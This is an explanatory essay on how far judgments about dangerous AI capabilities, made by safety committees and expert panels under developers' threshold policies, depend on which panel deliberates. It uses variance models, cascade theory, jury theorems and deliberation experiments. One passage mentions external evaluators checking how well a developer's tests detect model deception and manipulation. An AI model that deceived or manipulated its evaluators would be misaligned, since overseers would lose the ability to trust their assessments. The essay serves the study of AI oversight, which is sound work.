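# How far judgments of dangerous AI capabilities depend on which panel deliberates

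## What a panel judgment of dangerous AI capabilities is, and how its dependence on the panel is measured

A panel judgment of dangerous AI capabilities is a small group's conclusion about whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. The group works from test results. Testers may have found, for example, that a model solves most of a set of hacking exercises, or that it can explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The group must then judge whether what the model did in a test amounts to a danger in the world. Some of the companies that build the most advanced models have tied decisions about releasing them, and sometimes about developing them further, to the answer to that question.

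Another equally qualified group might read the same results and reach a different conclusion. If it would, the original conclusion depends partly on the choice of group, and anyone who relies on it has reason to ask how much.

### Thresholds, committees and evaluators

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and also during development of one that reaches the Critical level. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This wording may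 change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, began with a similar scheme. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists thresholds, but at each one it recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, so someone has to decide whether the argument is strong.

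Inside a developer, a safety committee often makes this judgment, and advises or decides on whether a model is safe to train further or release. OpenAI's committee, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, reads a report of the test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendations.

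An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's case for its safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

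### Why judgment remains after the tests

Part of the reason is that a test result doesn't directly show what the consequences in the world would be. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call this the "inference gap". Experts have to bridge it by interpretation, and in their pilot study two groups of cybersecurity experts interpreted the same data differently. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that the expected damage depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm a success would do. A test score is evidence about only some of these quantities. They also point out that developers' thresholds concern the model's ability rather than the resulting risk.

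Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users keep finding ways to get better performance from a model. A panel that accepts this must guess how far the model's real ability exceeds its measured score.

The thresholds are also open to interpretation. "Many" and "hardened" have no agreed numerical meaning, and even a threshold with a number in it still has to be interpreted. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, and whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one organisation's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Under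 OpenAI's framework, a threshold finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The company's model Astra went through such a judgment in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company concluded from several days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold, and two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with strengthened protections. For 25 days, the company acted on a judgment that neither confirmed nor ruled out Critical ability. That judgment depended on test scores and on a view about how much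 doubt should count as a reason to act.

### Two panels, one report

A panel is a small group that examines the same evidence and gives either a joint conclusion or a set of individual ratings. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among its members before they give their final judgments. To measure the effect of deliberation, organisers ask each member for an estimate before the discussion and another after it. In the IDEA protocol, which both groups of researchers led by Murray used, experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate alone again, and an organiser averages the final estimates. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make repeated individual estimates and see anonymous feedback on the group's answers between rounds.

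Suppose two equally qualified panels of four biologists meet, one on Monday and the other on Thursday, with no contact between them. Both read the same report, in which a new model correctly diagnosed 80 percent of failed laboratory procedures. Each member estimates the probability that the model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate degree produce a dangerous virus. If a panel's average estimate is above 50 percent, the developer will treat the model as having crossed a threshold.

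| Panel | First estimates (%) | Average | Final estimates (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 55 | 66, 68, 70, 72 | 69 |
| Thursday | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 45 | 28, 30, 32, 34 | 31 |

Monday's panel accepted an early argument that beginners give up because they cannot tell which step went wrong, and that the model removes this obstacle. On Thursday, somebody persuaded the panel that laboratory work depends on manual skill, and that nobody learns this skill from text.

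Within-group convergence means that differences among the members of one panel narrow during discussion. The within-panel spread, which is the variation among members of a single panel, fell from a range of 30 points to 6 in both panels. Group polarization means that a group moves, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. Monday's panel began a little above 50 and moved up, while Thursday's began a little below 50 and moved down. The between-panel spread, which is the variation among different panels' conclusions on the same case, grew from 10 points to 38.

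Panel dependence is how much a conclusion would change if another comparable panel judged the same evidence. In the example, it is large enough to reverse the decision. Convergence and polarization can both occur without it. If both panels had leaned high at the start and risen to 70, both would have polarized, but it would not have mattered which one the developer asked. Convergence can also occur without polarization, as it would have if Thursday's members had all settled near their starting average of 45.

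Herding means following other people's judgments instead of one's own information. It is harder to detect because it concerns why people change their judgments. Suppose the Monday member who began at 40 had read the model's raw answers and noticed that it often got quantities wrong, but kept silent because the others seemed sure, and then wrote down 66. That member herded, and the panel lost a piece of evidence. Now suppose the same member raised the point, heard a good reply and then wrote down 66. The table would look the same in both cases. Convergence alone therefore does not show that anything went wrong, since people who learn from one another also converge.

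### A model of the two kinds of spread

Statisticians separate the two kinds of spread by treating each member's final estimate as a sum:

judgment = common value + panel effect + individual effect

The common value is the average judgment that a very large number of comparable panels would give on this evidence. The panel effect shifts the judgments of all members of one panel together, whether because of who spoke first, which argument came up or how the chair put the question. The individual effect is the difference between a member's judgment and those of the rest of the panel. Both effects average zero over many panels and members, and in the model they are independent of each other.

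If *k* panels of *n* members each judge the evidence without contact, the average of all their estimates varies around the common value with a variance of

(between-panel variance)/*k* + (within-panel variance)/(*kn*)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 percentage points between panels and 6 points within them, so the variances are 144 and 36. A single panel of twelve has a variance of 144 + 36/12 = 147, and the square root of that is a typical error of about 12.1 points. Three panels of four have a variance of 144/3 + 36/12 = 51, or a typical error of about 7.1 points. Both arrangements use twelve people, so the second term is 3 in each case, and the whole gain comes from dividing the between-panel variance by three. Adding people to a single panel hardly helps, since even with a hundred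 members its typical error would be about 12.0 points.

Errors of this size matter most near a threshold. If the common value is 45 percent, the threshold is 50 percent and panel averages follow a normal distribution, the average of a single panel of twelve would be above the threshold about 34 percent of the time. In about 45 percent of cases, two such panels would disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. The average of three panels of four would be above it about 24 percent of the time.

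All this assumes that the panel effect is as large in a group of four as in a group of twelve, which may not be true. If discussion only moved members to the average of their independent first estimates, the between-panel variance would be inversely proportional to panel size. One panel of twelve would then provide as much information as three panels of four, so splitting the group would not help. Splitting helps to the extent that discussion shifts all of a panel's members in the same direction, regardless of the panel's size. Experiments are needed to measure how large this shift is among real experts.

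An analyst cannot estimate the panel effect from a single panel, even if its members agree closely. Every member's estimate contains the same panel effect, so subtracting one estimate from another cancels it and leaves only differences in individual effects. Monday's final range of 66 to 72 is consistent with a panel effect of 2 points or 20. Close agreement can even accompany a larger panel effect. In the example, discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart.

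The remedy is independent-panel replication, which means giving the same evidence and question to two or more panels that have no contact with each other. The variance among their averages, minus the within-panel variance divided by *n*, estimates the between-panel variance. Two panels can reveal a large disagreement, but they give only a very rough estimate of how much panels usually disagree. If the panel averages are normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on two panels, runs from a little under half the observed value to about 32 times it.

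### Kappa and alpha

Where panels give verdicts such as "crossed" and "not crossed", researchers often report kappa, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because dangerous capabilities may be rare among the models reviewed, in which case panels would often agree by chance. Suppose two panels judge the same hundred models and each finds that ten crossed a threshold. If each had assigned its ten "crossed" verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 82 models, mostly on "not crossed" verdicts. If they actually agree on 88, they have achieved 6 of the 18 further agreements possible, so kappa is only 0.33 even though the panels agree on 88 percent of the models.

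Krippendorff's alpha has the same end points but can also handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and numerical estimates, for which a difference of 2 points should count for less than a difference of 40. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement between raters on the same case and E is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the cases.

Both measures depend on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. Suppose the panels in the worked example, with their variance of 147, judge models that differ widely in danger, with common values that have a standard deviation of 30 points. Alpha is then about 0.86. If the models are similar, with a standard deviation of 5 points, alpha is about 0.15, although the panels disagree just as much about each model. Only a figure computed across separate panels is relevant to panel dependence, because an alpha computed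 among the members of one panel describes the spread within that panel.

### Reliability and accuracy

Agreement among panels shows that the procedure is reliable, meaning that repeating it would give much the same result, but not that the result is accurate. The common value in the statistical model is the average judgment of comparable panels, and it may be wrong. If every panel reads a report whose tests drew out half of what the AI system can do, all of them may settle on 30 percent when the right answer is 70. Panel dependence is then close to zero, but the error is 40 percentage points. Adding panels with the same report and the same training would reproduce the error.

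If judgments depend heavily on the panel, some of them must be inaccurate, though panels that agree can also be wrong. When one panel puts a probability at 69 percent and another puts the same probability at 31 percent, at least one of them is off by 19 percentage points or more, whatever the true value is. Their average could still be right.

Finding out whether panels are accurate requires comparing their estimates with evidence from outside the panels, such as controlled trials of what people can do with and without a model's help, or records of real incidents. This kind of evidence is scarce for AI. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that there is little data on harms directly traceable to the use of AI systems, which makes estimates of the risk hard to check.

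## What formal models predict when group members influence one another

Panel members may come to agree by averaging their estimates, deferring to one person, exchanging evidence or copying the people who spoke first. The differences among these processes become visible when several panels judge the same case, and formal models give some idea of how large those differences should be.

### Averaging and dominance

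Suppose each panel has three members whose first estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 around a common value. If the members only move to their average during discussion, the within-panel spread falls to zero. The between-panel spread stays at 1/√3, or 0.58, because each panel's conclusion is the average it already had. If everyone instead adopts the view of one member, picked without regard to who is right, the within-panel spread also falls to zero, but panels now differ from one another as much as individuals do, with a standard deviation of 1.

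Most discussions probably fall between these cases. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, members repeatedly revise their estimates to a weighted average of everyone's until they agree. The between-panel standard deviation is then the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If one member of a panel of three has half the influence and the other two have a quarter each, it is 0.61, hardly more than under equal averaging. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, it is 0.81. Influence therefore has to be very unequal to raise the figure much in a panel of three. Unequal influence can make a larger difference in a panel of twelve, where equal averaging would reduce the figure to 0.29 and dominance by one member would keep it at 1.0.

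A between-panel spread that grows during discussion therefore indicates a real group effect, since averaging alone cannot produce it. A spread that doesn't grow is harder to interpret. If one member's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other two members' have 1, equal averaging gives a panel estimate with a standard deviation of 0.49, and deferring to the best-informed member gives 0.40. Deference helps here, provided the panel can tell who is best informed.

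A weighted average of the first estimates always falls between the lowest and the highest of them. In the earlier example, the Monday panel of biologists finished at an average of 69 percent, and its highest first estimate was 70, so one dominant member could account for the whole shift. If the panel had finished at 80 percent, either someone would have had to introduce an argument that raised even the highest estimate, or the members would have had to push one another beyond where any of them started.

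### Information cascades

In some meetings, members hear one another's verdicts but not the reasons behind them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people in this position may stop using their own information.

Suppose nine members vote aloud, in turn, on whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each member has a private reading of the evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others' readings. A member whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

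The first member votes according to their own reading, which the second can infer from the vote. If the second member's reading agrees, they vote the same way. If it conflicts, the two readings cancel and they toss the coin. Suppose both vote "crossed". The third member knows that the first had a "crossed" reading and that the second probably did too. Even if the third member's own reading is "not crossed", the probability of "crossed" is still 57 percent, so they vote "crossed". Because the third member would have voted "crossed" with either reading, the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position as the third was. The fourth therefore votes "crossed" too, as does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which each person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

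If the first two votes differ, the readings behind them cancel and the third member votes as if first. If each member's reading is right with probability *p*, the first two votes are both right with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2 and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. For *p* = 0.7 these are 59.5 and 19.5 percent, and the remaining 21 percent are splits. Because a split restarts the process, a long sequence settles on the right answer with probability 59.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 75 percent, only five points better than one member alone. A majority of nine members who vote without hearing each other is right about 90 percent of the time.

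The same assumptions give the chance that two separate panels of nine would reach opposite verdicts on the same case:

| How the nine members vote | Verdict is right | All nine agree | Two such panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, with a majority deciding | 90% | 4% | 18% |
| Aloud in turn | 75% | 79% | 37% |
| Aloud in turn, after a first speaker who is right 71% of the time | 71% | 100% | 41% |
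| After telling each other all their readings | 90% | 100% | 18% |

Voting aloud makes unanimity about twenty times as common as under private voting, and it doubles the rate at which panels contradict each other. The order of speaking can decide the result. If two members read the evidence as "crossed" and seven as "not crossed", the panel will unanimously vote "crossed" whenever those two speak first. In a more extreme example from Banerjee, 99 of 100 diners have information favouring restaurant B, but all 100 go to restaurant A because the one person with contrary information chose first and A had a slightly better reputation to begin with. Banerjee describes the same kind of panel dependence in concluding that outcomes would be "very volatile across several plays of the same game".

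In the third row of the table, the first speaker is slightly better informed than the others. Everyone defers to this person, so the panel uses one reading and ignores the other eight. The later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old precaution against this. Judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority. This is only a partial remedy, since cascades can still form among the junior members. Banerjee's analysis suggests instead having the first few people choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Private first estimates extend this to the whole panel.

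The cascade model fits votes taken aloud in turn, as American drug advisory committees once took them, much better than open discussion. According to the 2021 review, when people can see each other's information as well as their choices, they eventually settle on the right answer. Finely graded answers also protect against cascades. A member who says "55 percent" instead of "65 percent" reveals a private doubt that a vote of "crossed" would conceal. The model therefore supports asking panels for probabilities and reasons before asking for a verdict.

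The economists Eyster and Rabin point out that if fully rational people settle on the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60 percent. Members of the panel that voted in turn would, if rational, know that their unanimous verdict had only about a 75 percent chance of being right. New evidence should also change their votes easily. After two "crossed" votes, one contrary public test result, as informative as a private reading, would be enough to make a doubtful third member vote "not crossed". A panel that is unanimous, 99 percent sure and often wrong must be making some further mistake, such as counting nine votes as nine separate pieces of evidence.

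### Which arguments the panel hears

Psychologists have two standard accounts of group polarization. According to persuasive-arguments theory, there is a limited pool of arguments on any question, and each member knows only some of them. If most of the pool favours one side, most members will lean that way at the start, and most of the arguments they hear from others will favour that side too. The new ones push them further. In social-comparison theory, people want to be seen in a good light. Members who thought themselves suitably cautious discover that others are just as cautious, so they become more cautious to avoid falling behind.

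Under persuasive-arguments theory, comparable panels draw on the same pool of arguments, but they can be expected to polarize in the same direction only if they voice most of it. Suppose the pool contains ten equally strong arguments, six for the conclusion that an AI model is dangerous and four against. If a panel has time for only three, picked at random, there is a one in three chance that most of them will be against. Two such panels will be pushed in opposite directions 44 percent of the time. If each voices seven arguments, the chance that a panel hears mostly arguments against falls to one in six. With nine, it is zero. Panels may therefore move apart without any bias or deference, because each had time for only some of the arguments and heard a different selection. Something like this happened to the two panels of biologists, since neither had any reason to reject the argument that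 persuaded the other.

Social comparison should make panels' judgments diverge mainly when their members admire different things. Security specialists may see expecting the worst as a sign of competence, while machine-learning researchers may have more respect for someone who sees through hype. Comparable panels with the same values should shift in the same direction. The two theories also suggest different remedies, because hiding members' positions from one another weakens social comparison but does not bring out a missing argument.

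Information that every member holds is more likely to come up than information that only one member holds, which is called the shared-information effect. If each person who knows a fact independently mentions it with probability 0.3, a panel of four has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of hearing a fact that all of them know and a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact that only one of them knows. This is wasteful, because the shared fact had already influenced everyone's first estimate and the other fact had influenced only one. The effect can also make panels differ. If two panels each include one person who knows a decisive fact, there is a 42 percent chance that exactly one panel will hear it.

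*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) presents a formal model in which members share some of their evidence, absorb some of what they hear and then vote. In this model, deliberation usually makes the majority more accurate. A vote without deliberation gives too much weight to evidence that many members hold, because each of them votes on it, and too little weight to members who know more. It also misses conclusions that require combining two members' evidence. For example, one member may know that an AI model can break into a certain kind of old software, and another that hospitals still run it.

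They also find four situations in which deliberation makes majorities less accurate. The first is when every member begins with different evidence, and the second is when members share very little but readily absorb what they hear. In the other two, some pieces of evidence are much easier than others to share or to absorb. In all four, accuracy falls because a few pieces of evidence spread through the group and end up counting several times. A striking anecdote about a model's behaviour could well spread like this, while a dull statistical objection stays with the one person who understood it.

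### Majorities whose errors are correlated

The 90 percent figure for private voting is an example of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. When each member is right 70 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of twenty-five is right about 98 percent of the time.

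Real panels don't satisfy the independence condition, even if they vote by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secrecy stops votes from influencing one another but leaves their common causes in place, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy room. Suppose that all members read the same test report, and that 80 percent of such reports are sound and 20 percent are misleading. If each member is right 80 percent of the time when the report is sound and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading, individual accuracy is 70 percent. A majority of nine is then right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if their votes were independent. Adding members won't raise accuracy above about 80 percent, because the majority of a large panel will almost always be wrong when the report is misleading.

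Condorcet's theorem requires that members' errors be independent and that each member be more likely to be right than wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes a "fundamental tension" between these conditions. Errors are independent only when their common causes are held fixed, but if the common cause is a misleading report, members are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, use assumptions that allow for this difficulty and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

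A common cause that reaches every panel makes their judgments more alike. In this example, two panels of nine that read the same report would disagree only about 7 percent of the time, although each is wrong about 20 percent of the time. A cause confined to one panel, such as all its members having trained in the same laboratory, instead increases the differences between panels.

### Is agreement among autonomous experts better evidence?

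In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén tries to prove the intuitive claim that a unanimous panel deserves more trust if its members made up their own minds. Dellsén calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' acceptance of it does not directly influence whether the expert accepts it. Autonomous experts can be persuaded by a colleague's argument, but they do not take the colleague's word for the conclusion. They can also take colleagues' views into account in private. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis for that purpose but still consider it when deciding what to believe.

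Dellsén compares two groups of equal size. The first premise is that acceptance is less interdependent in the autonomous group, where the degree of dependence is

Pr(all members accept) / (product of each member's probability of accepting)

The second premise is that each member of one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim overall. It follows that the autonomous group is less likely to accept the claim unanimously. According to the third premise, the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously if it is true. Bayes's theorem then gives the conclusion:

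Pr(true | all accept) = Pr(true) × Pr(all accept | true) / Pr(all accept)

The numerator is the same for both groups and the denominator is smaller for the autonomous one, so its agreement is the better evidence.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra and the second premise but rejects the third. Dellsén defends the third as a way of holding expertise constant, arguing that a group more likely to agree on truths would have an unfair advantage. Wright replies that interdependent groups agree more often in general, so if they agree no more often on truths, all their extra agreement must be on falsehoods, which is what the proof was meant to show. Wright adds that if holding expertise constant justified this premise, it should also justify assuming that the groups are equally likely to agree on a falsehood, and that assumption reverses the conclusion.

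Some numbers make the reversal easier to see. Suppose the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true:

| | Autonomous group | Interdependent group, if equally likely to agree on a truth | Interdependent group, if equally likely to agree on a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept when the claim is true | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| All accept when it is false | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| All accept overall | 25% | 35% | 35% |
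| Claim is true, given that all accept | 80% | 57% | 86% |

For a group of three, every column is compatible with experts who each accept the claim 65 percent of the time when it is true and 35 percent of the time when it is false, so the experts could be equally competent in every column. The degree of dependence is the same in the last two columns.

Dellsén notes that the proof still works when the interdependent group is better at agreeing on truths, provided that group's dependence exceeds the other's by a larger factor than this advantage. In the last column of the table, the dependence is 1.4 times as great and the advantage is a factor of 1.5, so the condition fails. Wright objects that the condition again assumes, without argument, that the extra agreement falls mostly on falsehoods. In correspondence that Wright reports, Dellsén replied that the comparison concerns only groups that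 have already agreed, so it is irrelevant that dependence might help a group reach a correct agreement. This reply does not rescue the proof, because the bottom row of the table also assumes that the groups have agreed, and the answer still depends on how often each would have agreed if the claim were true and if it were false.

Wright's second objection is that autonomy differs from statistical independence. If one expert explains to another why an alternative hypothesis fails, and the second checks the reasoning and accepts it, their conclusions become correlated, though neither has deferred to the other. Together they may rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone.

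Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because experts who defer leave their own skills unused. When experts with different skills think for themselves, the group examines a claim from more angles and is less likely to accept it in error. Wright calls this "critical triangulation". It supports the conclusion that autonomous groups agree on something false less often, which is weaker than Dellsén's conclusion. Their agreement is also better evidence if autonomy reduces false agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement as a whole. This is plausible for real experts but needs evidence. The argument also makes variety as important as autonomy, since ten experts with identical skills would all check a claim in the same way even if they thought for themselves.

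Wright has the stronger argument. Deciding how much weight to give a panel's unanimity requires knowing how often panels of that kind are unanimous about AI models that turn out to be harmless. That rate can't be inferred from how independently the members think or from their agreement in the current case.

### Why good discussion should produce agreement

We should also expect a panel that works well to converge. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on. Each person's opinion is evidence about what that person has seen, so a rational listener keeps adjusting until there is nothing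 left to learn from it. Experts who still disagree after a long discussion must have started from different assumptions or failed to treat each other's opinions as evidence.

Exchanging opinions is still a poor substitute for exchanging evidence. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss and must estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50 percent and agree at once, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. The panel in the last row of the voting table exchanges its evidence, and its members all agree. It is right as often as the private majority, and it contradicts its counterpart half as often as the panel that votes aloud in turn does.

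If two panels collectively hold much the same knowledge, pooling all of it should bring the panels closer to each other, as well as bringing the members of each panel closer together. In the ten-argument example, panels that had time for nine arguments always leaned the same way. If discussion reduces disagreement within such panels but increases it between them, then at least one panel missed something it needed to hear, or some members had more influence than their evidence deserved.

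## Experiments on what discussion does to group judgments

In several experiments, discussion brought the members of each group closer together and moved the groups apart. In other experiments, people became more accurate after they talked. One experiment with more than 5,000 people produced both results.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

This research began in 1961 with a master's thesis by James Stoner, a management student at MIT, who tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Participants advised imaginary people on how much risk to take. In one dilemma of this kind, a writer who lives comfortably off cheap westerns is considering a serious novel that could make her reputation or fail. Each participant wrote down the lowest chance of success at which the writer should go ahead, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. Groups of about five then discussed the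 dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Researchers called this the "risky shift" and reproduced it in a dozen countries.

The name "risky shift" turned out to be wrong, because discussing other dilemmas made groups more cautious. When a father of two with a low-paid job and no savings considered selling his life insurance to buy shares, most people advised against it, and discussion made them more opposed. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported a similar effect on attitudes. French students who already liked their president liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew. Moscovici and Zavalloni called the general effect group polarization.

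The average shifts were reliable but small. Individual groups could still shift a lot, and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, notes that some ended up more extreme than any member had been at the start. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found support for both main explanations, persuasive arguments and social comparison, with larger effects for arguments. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) later added a simpler cause. They controlled how often each member spoke about an issue and heard others speak about it, and found that people became more extreme just by repeating their own view. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

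None of this work shows how much a conclusion depends on the panel, because groups can all polarize in the same direction. To measure this, researchers have to give many groups the same case and compare their answers.

### Many juries, one case

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries made up of more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries considered punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. Jurors made private judgments before deliberating. These judgments were either sums of money or ratings of how severely the defendant deserved to be punished.

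Deliberation made juries' dollar awards, which were already erratic, both more erratic and larger. Taking the median of the jurors' private figures would instead give steadier awards than individual jurors do, because the extreme figures would drop out. Juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of the sums their members had first written down. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for more money persuade people more easily than arguments for less. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Sunstein adds that in 27 percent of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Averaging or deference alone could not explain an award higher than that member's figure.

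Some of the extra variability may come from the awards being larger. If deliberation tripled every award, a $1 million gap between two juries would grow to $3 million, although the ratio between their awards would stay the same. Because a defendant pays in dollars, the choice of jury would matter three times as much to them.

Deliberation affected the ratings differently, raising the high ones and lowering the low ones, as group polarization predicts. This pushes severe and mild cases further apart, but it doesn't show that juries hearing the same case disagreed more. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book on some twenty such experiments, reports that jurors share moral intuitions about how reprehensible a defendant's conduct is, yet their awards are unpredictable. People who agree about how bad something is can still choose very different numbers on a scale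 with no upper limit. A panel faces the same difficulty when it estimates the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars, but largely avoids it when it rates the danger from 0 to 10.

### Like-minded groups in two cities

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each drawn from a single city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members of each group agreed more closely after the discussion, but the gap between the cities widened, because Boulder's groups moved to the left on all three issues and those from Colorado Springs moved to the right. In a 1970 experiment with high school students, discussing racial issues likewise increased prejudice in groups whose members already scored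 high on it and reduced it in groups whose members scored low.

The Colorado experiment had 63 participants, a small sample for the general warning about deliberation that people often draw from it. It shows how discussion can magnify a difference in recruitment, but it doesn't strictly measure panel dependence, because the organisers chose the two sets of groups for their different opinions. Suppose one evaluator draws its panel from security specialists who already worry about AI, and another draws its panel from machine-learning engineers who mostly don't. Both panels could be well qualified. If they behave like the people in Colorado, a moderate gap between their first estimates will become a large gap between their final ones, and each panel will look more united than it did at the start.

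Researchers also could not tell which city had moved closer to the truth, because the questions were largely about values. To measure accuracy, they need questions with known answers.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used questions of this kind but allowed no discussion. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, seated each student in a separate cubicle, and asked about facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, the students saw the average of the group's previous answers on some questions, every member's answers on others, and no one else's answers on the rest.

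When students could see other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply and they became more confident, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it, so the range would have misled someone consulting the group.

A piece of arithmetic that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to show what went wrong and what didn't. For any set of estimates,

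average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 50 and three experts begin at 20, 40 and 60. Their average is 40. If they converge on 38, 40 and 42, their average is still wrong by 10, but the members' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 19 to about 10. Similarly, the students in Zurich became more accurate as individuals, on the logarithmic scale that the study used, by moving towards an average that somebody outside the group could have calculated from their first answers. Their convergence also hid how uncertain the group had been.

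The kind of average people see also matters. The right answer to the murder question was 198, but a few very high guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 838. The geometric mean, which gives large outliers much less weight, was 174. Students in the first condition saw ordinary averages, which were far too high. Since most of their own guesses were too low, these averages pulled them in the right direction and their collective error fell slightly, though with a different set of questions ordinary averages could have increased it.

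Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich groups had failed to improve because they exchanged numbers without reasons. They gave students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 similar questions and let groups of 8 to 10 discuss each one for 90 seconds in an online chat. Second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone and answered twice did not improve on any. Agreement within the chat groups increased on more than 80 percent of the questions.

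This is good evidence that discussion helps the people who take part, but it contradicts the Zurich experiment less than it seems to. The accuracy figures describe individual students, and individuals became more accurate in Zurich too. The results differ on whether a group's average also improves. Unless it does, discussion gives an outsider nothing better than a set of private estimates.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that social influence can change the accuracy of a group's estimates, even when people exchange only numbers. In their online experiment with 1,360 people, participants in networks of 40 revised their estimates after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them. Everyone in the decentralized networks had the same number of connections, while in the centralized ones a single person was connected to everybody else. *On the graph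 theory of majority illusions* reports that influence in decentralized networks improved both the individual estimates and the group's average. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that centralized groups were more likely to become less accurate, because the person in the middle had a disproportionate effect on everyone else.

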